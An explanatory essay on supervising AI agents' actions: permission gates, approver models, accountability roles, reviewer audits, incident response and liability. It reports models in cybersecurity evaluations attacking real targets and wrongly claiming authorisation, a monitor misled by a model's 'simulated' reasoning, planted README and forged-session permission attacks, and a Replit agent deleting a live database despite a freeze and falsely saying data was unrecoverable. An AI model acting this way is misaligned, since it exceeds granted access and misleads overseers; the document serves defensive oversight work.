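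Doubt didn't reliably stop the model either. In reruns from the point where it settled on the PyPI plan, it wrote that the target might be real in about 11% of runs. Stronger evidence of a real system raised that share to 88%, but the model acted outside the exercise in about 45% of runs with or without that evidence. Only an explicit statement that the server was live on the public internet stopped the original upload every time.

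Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake, which shows the difference between the second and third claims. It identified its target as a real company with a name similar to the fictional one's, but treated the company as part of the exercise. When the researchers asked whether it had authorisation, it answered yes in 75% of samples, and in one exchange put the probability at 95%. When they then asked who had granted it, the model acknowledged in every sample that nobody had.

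In reruns, adding a registration record that showed the company had existed for years barely changed how often Opus 4.7 acted against it (67%, compared with 69% without the record). A banner stating that access was not permitted cut the rate to 23%, and a note from the operator forbidding access cut it to zero. Asking who had authorised the action was more useful than asking how sure the model was.

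Anthropic also changed its reading of the incidents. Its first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026), treated them as closer to operational failures because the models kept writing that everything was simulated. In September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based only on their own statements.

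The conditions were unusual, because the prompts told the models to attack something and the models ran without their normal security safeguards. Anthropic also relied heavily on other models to classify the results. It considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, and METR, an independent evaluator, is investigating. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Even the lower rate is too high to let a model approve its own actions.

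### Three requirements for access control

A security control has to work even when the thing it controls is wrong or under someone else's influence. Since the 1970s, engineers have called a mechanism that meets this standard a reference monitor. It must check every access, be impossible for anything it controls to tamper with, and be small enough for people to verify. An agent's self-reported confidence does badly on all three requirements. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) recommends reference monitors as a model for supervising coding agents.

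**Whatever authorises an action must check every access.** An agent that asks only when it feels unsure leaves its other actions unchecked. In reruns of the Opus 4.7 incident, questions about ownership or authorisation appeared in the model's reasoning in 1.5% of cases. A harness could require the agent to give a numerical confidence rating with every tool call, which would meet this requirement but not the other two.

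**A control must be protected from tampering by the agent it controls.** The agent produces its own confidence score, so anything that influences the agent can also influence the score. Suppose a downloaded project's README says that the maintainers have approved the cleanup script and that it is safe to run without asking. If the agent accepts this, the same text will lead it to propose the script and make it more confident in doing so, which means a confidence threshold is weakest against the kind of attack it most needs to stop.

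Messages that appear to come from the user aren't necessarily reliable evidence of permission either. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) reports experiments in which Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI all loaded a forged record from a saved session as though the user had written it. Anyone able to edit the saved session could therefore insert a permission that nobody gave.

Whatever authorises an action must be small enough to verify. A person can read a rule that blocks the folder of login keys and test it in a minute, but nobody can inspect a large model and establish when its stated confidence of 99% is trustworthy. Anthropic examined the Mythos 5 incident with its most advanced tools for studying a model's internal workings and still called the results inconclusive on their own.

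Developers could instead train agents to use less power, but training doesn't enforce a limit. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites a test of 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose a more powerful tool than necessary more than 30% of the time. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) describes training a small model to avoid this. After the first round of training, the model still chose an unnecessarily powerful tool 45% of the time on the same 544 scenarios. Further training on similar tasks reduced this to 38%, and adding an explicit instruction reduced it to 27%. The improvement is useful, but the paper recommends keeping permission gates because training can't guarantee that an agent will stay within its limits.

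*From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) quotes Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 security design principle that "the default situation is lack of access". Under that principle, an agent has only the access someone has granted it, however confident it is about its next command, so the control works even when the agent has no doubts.

### Showing the approver the agent's explanation

While developing auto mode, Anthropic found that a separate approver did worse on the set of real overeager actions when it received the agent's messages and tool outputs as well as the user's messages and the tool calls. If an agent's confidence were good evidence, reading the agent's reasons should have helped the approver. Anthropic thinks that a shorter record is easier to read and gives the agent's framing less influence. An agent might write, for instance, that the user had implicitly approved an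 action earlier.

The approver had the lowest miss rate when the user's messages were removed too and it saw only tool calls, but it then blocked actions that users had plainly requested. It needed the user's words to recognise permission, and apparently did better without the agent's commentary on them.

Anthropic doesn't publish the size of the drop, and the set contained only 52 actions. Anthropic also added the messages and the tool outputs together, so the test can't separate their effects. Yang and colleagues found that tool outputs alone made little difference when requests were vague (the miss rate was 58% without them and 62% with them) and helped once the scope was clear, as the wrongly cancelled jobs showed. The agent's persuasion is therefore more likely to have caused the drop in Anthropic's test.

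The cybersecurity incidents support this. Anthropic ran several monitors over the records afterwards. One that read the models' reasoning missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated and nobody was at risk. Auto mode's approver, which doesn't read the reasoning, would have blocked two of the three main incidents. Reading an agent's reasoning still helps show what it intends, and the same monitor caught the other incidents, but an approver shouldn't accept that reasoning as grounds for approval.

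### Using doubt to tighten supervision

An agent's stated uncertainty is still useful. If an agent reports being unsure which database is live, the supervisor learns something important and only has to answer one question. Checking a needless doubt takes a few minutes, but acting on misplaced certainty can destroy the database. A sensible rule is therefore that stated uncertainty may add review but stated confidence may never remove it.

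The rule works best when the agent can ask easily. In the study by Ji and colleagues, Codex-5.1-mini asked a clarifying question in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's own harness but only 10.5% in OpenCode. They suspect the difference comes from whether the harness gives the model a dedicated way to ask. Similarly, one of the models in the cybersecurity incidents lost its target midway and went looking for others. When Anthropic reran that moment with a clear, penalty-free way to abandon the task, the model took it every time.

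The agents asked more questions as the target became vaguer, but a larger potential loss made little difference. A team therefore can't rely on the agent to ask before running a dangerous command. The harness has to stop those commands whether or not the agent has doubts. The agent's questions can still catch ambiguities that no rule anticipated.

If the agent asks for approval every time it has a doubt, it will tire out the person answering, and an attacker could cause this deliberately. It is better for the agent to raise doubts about the goal as one specific question before work begins ("Do you mean the local branches or the ones on the server?"). If doubts arise during the work, the agent can refer them to the approver model or choose a reversible step, such as moving a folder instead of deleting it.

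A team can give an agent more freedom when its estimates prove accurate, just as a manager gives more freedom to an engineer with good judgement. In both cases, someone else grants the freedom, based on a record that other people can check. This addresses the strongest objection, that it seems arbitrary to deny an agent the freedom an engineer can earn. The team could compare several months of the agent's estimates with the actual results, then write an allow rule for a type of command that rarely fails and does little damage. The rule would authorise the command even when the agent was unsure. The record would still be weak evidence of how the agent behaves when it reads planted instructions.

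### Does the rule limit second-model approvers?

An approver such as auto mode is also a language model giving an opinion, so the same argument appears to rule it out. Planted text can mislead it, and nobody can verify it completely. But applying the rule strictly would mean sending every command back to a person, which would be a poor substitute because people missed 86% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's test.

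There are good reasons to trust the approver's verdict more than the agent's own confidence. The approver has no task to finish, the harness controls when it is called regardless of the agent's doubts, and researchers can measure its errors on actions with known answers. But permission still comes from whoever decided which kinds of action the approver may approve. The approver only judges whether a particular call is one of those kinds.

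How well it does this depends on how clearly that person has set the limits. With the original requests, Yang and colleagues found no significant difference between how often the approvers blocked permitted and forbidden actions. A stronger model seemed to help only in Claude Code. With Claude Opus 5.5 as the approver, misses fell from 10 in 24 to 1 in 24, but only because the model refused to answer any request that reached the slower check. Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. In another set of tasks, false blocks rose from 23 to 134 out of 224 permitted actions.

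An approver can confuse how much damage an action might do with whether anyone authorised it. Codex's approver did this when it allowed actions because the damage seemed small, even though it had rated them as poorly authorised. A small potential loss is a reason to review an action less closely, but it doesn't mean that anyone has agreed to it.

The rule therefore allows second-model approvers but limits what they can approve. An approver may allow a push to the agent's own branch because a person has already decided to allow such pushes and tolerate an occasional mistake. However confident it is, it shouldn't be able to override a deny rule, widen the agent's access or release the production credential, because a wrong answer there would do more harm than anyone has agreed to risk.

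## Naming who is accountable and auditing the supervision

When an agent deletes a database, the server's log usually shows who started the session. That person may have approved a command they didn't understand, or may have been away. A colleague may have given the agent the password, and a manager may have decided to let a second model approve commands. An organisation that waits until after the deletion to decide who is accountable will probably choose the person named in the log. It should instead name a person beforehand as the accountable owner, who answers for what the agent was permitted to do and for what it did.

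### Five roles

Someone has to give the agent access, set its task, approve its actions, stop it if necessary, and answer for any harm. The company with the online shop could assign these roles as follows.

| Role | What this person decides | Who does it at the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Grants access | Which files, hosts and credentials the agent can reach | The security lead |
| Sets the task | What the agent should do and what is off limits | The developer who starts the session |
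| Approves actions | Whether a command may run or a change may be merged | A second developer who knows the code |
| Stops the agent | When to end a session and cancel its credentials | The engineer on call, or anyone who sees harm |
| Answers for harm | Whether the whole arrangement is acceptable | The head of engineering |

One person can hold several of these roles, but whoever sets the task shouldn't also be able to widen the agent's access. A developer with a deadline feels the inconvenience of a blocked host much more than the risk of allowing it. Many people should be able to stop the agent, because stopping it by mistake usually means only repeating some work.

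The owner needs enough authority to refuse a deployment or pay for a backup. A junior developer who can do neither is a poor choice, however often they use the agent. In a one-person project, one person holds all five roles and can separate them only by time, by setting the limits before starting work.

IMDA divides the work by department. Leaders set the permitted uses, product teams build and monitor the agent, cybersecurity teams set baseline protections and respond to incidents, and users follow the usage policy and report problems. In one of its examples, PwC Singapore uses an agent to draft sections of internal reports. The owner of that use remains accountable for it, while a risk team advises on controls, developers maintain the agent, and the people who use the drafts check them. Dividing the work by department is a reasonable starting point, but each role needs a named person and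 a deputy.

### What deployers and suppliers should do

Under IMDA's framework, an organisation that deploys an agent remains accountable for what the agent does, even if another company built it. The organisation should use its contracts to settle who is responsible for security, performance and data protection. It should also ask suppliers to disclose what the agent can do and how it handles data, and look for features such as a separate identity for each agent and a log of its tool calls. If a supplier can't provide these, IMDA suggests using another product or giving the agent less sensitive work.

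The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies advise developers to give each agent its own cryptographic identity and build in points where people can interrupt it. They advise developers and vendors to make the agent keep comprehensive logs by default, and vendors and operators to write policies that define who is legally accountable and who owns the risk. The agencies don't say how a vendor and an operator should divide responsibility when both made mistakes, so the contract between them matters a good deal.

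The agencies are particularly worried about chains of agents. In their example, several agents approve a payment that turns out to be wrong. Each agent handled only part of the decision and the logs are fragmented, so nobody can easily tell which component or design choice caused the error. The agencies recommend that each delegation from one agent to another have an expiry time and a record of who granted what.

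The Australian Government's standard for its own agencies requires them to assign a human to be accountable for decisions that result from AI agents. It also suggests keeping records that trace this accountability back to the agents' actions, and setting clear terms for outside systems that exchange data with the agents.

### What a useful record contains

A good record lets someone who wasn't there reconstruct an action without having to ask the agent. For each consequential action, it should contain:

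- the agent's own identity, the person responsible for it, and whether it was acting on that person's behalf
- the user's request, in the user's words
- the exact command and the targets it resolved to
- what the approver saw, including any preview or warning
- the decision, who or what made it, when, and under which rule
- the effects, as measured by something other than the agent

IMDA and the Australian Signals Directorate both recommend giving each agent a separate identity. IMDA wants a central system to issue and track these identities, and the Directorate recommends regularly comparing such a register with the agents that are actually running. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) shows why this matters through case studies in which people manipulated agents into working against their owners. Those involved often assumed that the owner was responsible, but the agents lacked the verifiable identity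 and reliable authentication that would have made this assumption safe.

What the approver saw is easy to leave out of the record, but without it an investigator can't distinguish a careless decision from a badly designed prompt. An approver who was shown only `make clean` had no way to know that the command would delete the source code, whereas one who was shown the list of files to be deleted bears more responsibility for approving it.

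UT Austin's lecture slides *Authorization you build* explain how to tie an approval to one exact action. The program prepares a full description of the action and computes its digest, a short code that changes if any detail changes. The approval contains this digest, the approver's identity, an expiry time 15 minutes away and a number that works only once. Just before acting, the program checks that the description and the conditions are still the same. For a forced push, the description could name the branch, the old commit and the new one. If a colleague pushed more work after the approval, the branch would no longer be at the old commit and someone would have to decide again.

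The slides also give a strong reason for checking effects independently. In July 2025, an agent on the programming platform Replit ran a destructive change on a live database, despite repeated instructions to freeze the code. The change erased records of about 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies. The agent then falsely reported that the data could not be restored, which could have led a user to give up on recoverable data.

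*The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) argues that records captured by the surrounding infrastructure should replace agents' self-reports as the only source of truth. Those records are the right source for establishing what happened to a database, but the agent's messages are still worth keeping because they show what the user was told before making a decision.

The agent must not be able to alter these logs, so they belong on a system where it has no write access. They also need protection from people, because a complete log of commands and outputs will probably contain passwords and customer records, which make a carelessly stored log a new target for attackers.

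### PegasusAI Studio

PegasusAI Studio is a web service in which scientists use agents to build and run large computations on shared research computers. *Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes how the service makes the agents accountable to the facilities that own those computers.

Every agent runs under the account of the scientist who is logged in, with that scientist's credential for the scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to machines. There is no shared account, and the agent has no rights that the scientist lacks. The approval rules depend on what the agent wants to do:

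- It can read logs, documentation and job status without asking.
- It can edit files in the scientist's workflow and data folders without asking.
- It must ask before writing anywhere else in the home folder, since it could otherwise change its own permission settings.
- It must ask before submitting a workflow (a set of linked jobs) to the shared computers, even if the scientist has turned off confirmation for routine shell commands.

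Studio's developers describe three levels of autonomy. At "assist", the agent proposes changes and the scientist makes them. At "approve", the default, the agent makes changes itself but follows the rules above. At "autopilot", it acts without confirmation.

Thareja and colleagues haven't moved any class of action to autopilot because they first want evidence that the agent can perform it reliably without human correction. One candidate for autopilot is resubmitting a workflow after a repair. To collect the evidence, Studio records each failed run, whether the scientist asked the agent for help, and how the next run ended. It then asks the scientist whether the agent's suggestion fixed the problem. At the time of writing, the team had no answers to evaluate, and most users were the developers or collaborators who knew the system.

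Two runs of a workflow that reconstructs images of the black hole M87 failed because three of its four software containers were missing. The agent found the cause, rebuilt the containers with the scientist's approval and resubmitted the workflow, which then completed all 55 jobs. The developers chose this case themselves and present it as a demonstration that the system works as designed, so it would be weak evidence for removing the approval step. They were right to keep that step.

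Even with "nothing on autopilot", a person doesn't see everything, because edits inside the project already go ahead without approval. The scheduler also lists an agent's job as the scientist's own, so its records don't show which of them submitted it. The agent could have its own identity, linked to the scientist's and with no more rights than the scientist has.

The other gap is deliberate. Studio stores prompts and tool call details, including shell commands, only if the scientist agrees. Although this protects unpublished research, after an incident the facility might know whose jobs ran but not which commands the agent used. A company that lets agents touch production systems should always log those commands and tell its staff that it does.

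### Blaming the person who clicked "approve"

Naming an approver may make things easier for everyone else while putting the approver at a disadvantage. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that when a complex automated system fails, blame often falls on the nearest human operator, who had limited control over it. Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone" because they absorb the blame and protect the technology, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver.

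One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators misread the situation and shut off pumps that were supplying cooling water, and the press initially blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a critical tank, and the plant's managers had ignored recurring problems with clogged filters. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its software had failed to recognise her, and the car's built-in automatic braking was switched off while Uber's software was driving. Within days, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges.

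In Anthropic's experiment, reviewers approved 86% of clearly dangerous commands. A company that knows this and still relies on ordinary approval prompts gets little protection from them, though it can blame whoever approved the command.

Elish doesn't claim that operators are always blameless or always blamed. In the 1980s, software errors caused the Therac-25 radiation machine to give patients massive overdoses. The technicians could not see the malfunction, and blame fell on the manufacturer. Investigators had already spent months looking for the cause when the press reported the accidents, which is a good reason to finish an investigation before naming a culprit.

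People can also shift the blame to the machine. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) describes a reversed crumple zone, in which the model absorbs the blame and protects the people and institutions behind it. After the Replit deletion, the agent wrote that it had "destroyed months of your work in seconds". A statement like this can sound like accepting responsibility, but the agent can't compensate anyone, and it didn't decide to use one credential for both testing and production.

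### When it is fair to hold the approver responsible

*A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) distinguishes accountable people, who have room to decide as well as exposure to punishment, from people in a moral crumple zone, who have only the exposure. According to *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), an effective overseer must be able to change the outcome, have access to the relevant knowledge, be in control of their own actions, and intend to do the job properly.

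For someone approving an agent's commands, this comes down to four practical conditions:

- **Information:** The approver could see what the command would affect and whether anyone could undo it.
- **Time:** The approver could stop to inspect it, and wasn't answering the eightieth prompt of the day.
- **Authority:** The approver could refuse without being punished for the delay.
- **Competence:** The approver knew the system well enough to recognise the danger. IMDA notes that people who use agents to write software may lack the expertise to review it.

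If any of these four conditions was missing, the person who designed the approval process should answer for that. If all four were present and the approver approved without reading, it is fair to hold the approver responsible.

The design of an oversight system can also take away the approver's real choice. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment in which an AI system limited overseers to six, four, two or one possible intervention. Having fewer options did not change how responsible the overseers thought the AI and its developer were. The researchers recommend that designers give overseers the knowledge and causal influence that moral responsibility requires. An approval prompt whose only practical answer is "yes" falls short of this, because the approver can't change the outcome.

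No accountable owner can watch every action of an agent that makes hundreds of tool calls. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) distinguish being answerable for harm from being to blame for it. The person who sets an agent's limits owes an explanation for any harm they were supposed to guard against, even if they acted reasonably. They deserve blame only if they can neither justify what they did nor offer a good excuse.

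Suppose the shop's agent finds a previously unknown flaw in its sandbox and leaks customer records. The head of engineering must explain to customers which limits were in place and why they seemed sufficient, but may not deserve blame. The company that supplied the sandbox must also answer for the leak, because its product failed to enforce limits that the shop had set properly. Baum and colleagues argue that each owes a full account, since one party's responsibility doesn't reduce the other's. They also hold that an organisation should not deploy an agent until it can oversee that agent properly.

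This is a good reply to Elish because it bases the owner's responsibility on decisions the owner controlled. It is less reassuring for an employee whose manager treats every request for an explanation as an accusation. An organisation can reduce that risk by writing the four conditions into its policy before anything goes wrong.

### Auditing the approvers

To rely on human approval, a team needs to know how well its own reviewers do. There are four main ways to find out.

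| Measure | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate | A reviewer who never refuses anything | A perfect reviewer also refuses very little if dangerous requests are rare |
| Response time | Approvals too fast for anyone to have read the request | A slow answer may mean the reviewer was away from the desk |
| Planted test prompts | Whether reviewers catch known dangers | They measure only the dangers the team thought to include |
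| Sampled sessions | Vague requests, overly broad rules and harm that nobody noticed | A small random sample will miss rare events |

IMDA recommends tracking reviewers' refusal rates and response times, and treats a low refusal rate or short response times as possible signs of rubber-stamping. It also suggests looking for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from everyone else's. These figures are easy to collect, but they only show which reviewers to examine more closely, since an unusual reviewer may be the only one reading the prompts.

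A planted test directly measures how often supervisors miss dangerous commands. As in Anthropic's experiment, the harness shows a dangerous command that never runs, then reveals the test and presents the real request for a decision. Airport security scanners similarly add a fictional weapon to the image of a real bag from time to time.

The tests should resemble the team's own near misses, such as a push to the wrong branch or a migration aimed at the live database. Some should be harmless requests that look alarming, because otherwise a reviewer could score perfectly by refusing everything. Staff should know that tests happen but not when. Knowing this may make them more alert, which is welcome as long as the tests continue.

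A perfect score is weaker evidence than it appears. A reviewer who misses 5% of dangerous commands has about a 4.6% chance (0.95⁶⁰) of catching all 60 in a row, so after 60 tests without a miss, a team can't rule out a true miss rate of about 5%. After only 10 such tests, it can't rule out a rate of 26%, and ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300. If six reviewers share the 60 tests equally, each takes only 10, and the team learns little about any one of them. At one test a week, a single reviewer would need more than a year to reach 60.

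Exposing a bad reviewer takes far fewer tests than showing that a good one is reliable. Someone as inattentive as Anthropic's testers would catch three dangerous commands in a row only about once in 400 attempts. A team can therefore find out in a few weeks that its approval process doesn't work, but may never collect enough tests to show that it is safe for a production database. No study described here tested whether planted prompts make people who approve agents' commands more careful, though that seems plausible.

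Someone other than the original approver should read the whole record of each sampled session and note each action they would have refused. IMDA's framework gives the example of Dayos, where a designated reviewer checks a selection of the company's fully automated IT requests every two weeks. These requests are all reversible, so the company can still correct an error it finds late. For riskier work, a team should read every session that touched production and a random sample of the rest. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends prioritizing cases where a safeguard was triggered or a human refused an action.

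Auditors can test an automated approver with the same planted commands, running hundreds of them in an afternoon. The audit should also check stored permissions, because a new rule that lets all Python commands run without approval may matter more than a month of good answers to approval prompts.

### After an incident

Suppose the shop's agent has deleted a table of customer orders. The team should do the following, roughly in this order.

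1. **Stop the agent.** Cancel its session and everything it started, including jobs on other machines, which may keep running after the session ends. IMDA suggests deciding in advance which alerts should halt an agent until someone has looked and which can wait for a scheduled review.
2. **Revoke its credentials.** Do this at the service that issued them, because ending the session doesn't disable a key that the agent has copied into a script or sent elsewhere.
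3. **Preserve the records.** Copy the session log, the approvals and the permission settings, and save the state of the affected systems. Restoring a backup over the damaged database could destroy evidence. If the agent ran in a disposable container, pause the container instead of deleting it.
4. **Restore the data.** Load the backup into a separate database and check it before switching over. Ask the database provider what is recoverable, and don't accept the agent's answer.
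5. **Narrow the permissions.** Before anyone restarts the agent, remove the rule or credential that made the deletion possible, and look for the same one in other projects.

The order can change. If a stolen key is still in use, revoking it comes first. If customers can't place orders, the team may have time to save only the most important records before it starts restoring service. Someone should also find out quickly whether the law requires the company to notify a regulator or its customers.

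The Australian Signals Directorate advises organisations to develop and test these procedures beforehand. One simple rehearsal is to start a harmless agent in a test environment, ask the engineer on call to stop it, and measure how long its credential takes to stop working.

The agencies recommend investigating with Causal Analysis using System Theory, a method that looks for causes across the whole system. The shop's investigators would ask why the agent had a credential that could delete orders, who last reviewed it, and why the prompt didn't include the database's name. These questions make it harder to close the case by concluding only that the developer clicked yes.

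### Legal liability

An agent isn't a legal person, so nobody can sue it or collect damages from it. Claims are made against people and companies instead, mostly under existing law on contracts, negligence and defective products. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger its website chatbot had misinformed. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The case was a small claim about wrong information, and the decision doesn't bind other courts.

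California later wrote a similar principle into law. Since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't escape liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still argue that something else caused the harm or that someone else was also at fault.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, so a person harmed by a defect doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was negligent. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it applies to products placed on the market after that date. It would be little help to the online shop, because it covers injury and damage to private property and data, but not the loss of data used for professional purposes. If an agent deletes the order database, the shop's claim against the supplier will depend mainly on their contract,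 which may limit the damages.

In many countries, an employer is liable to outsiders for its employees' negligence at work, so an employee who approves a harmful command is more likely to face discipline than a lawsuit. A negligence claim depends largely on whether the company took reasonable care, so its access limits, audit results and rehearsals could all become evidence.

*The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* proposes strict liability, meaning liability without proof of fault, so that companies can't avoid responsibility by pointing to an agent's apparent reasoning. This is not the general rule. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make it easier for victims to prove claims involving AI, but withdrew it in 2025. Baum and colleagues defend "strict" answerability, but they mean a moral duty to explain and leave open who should pay.
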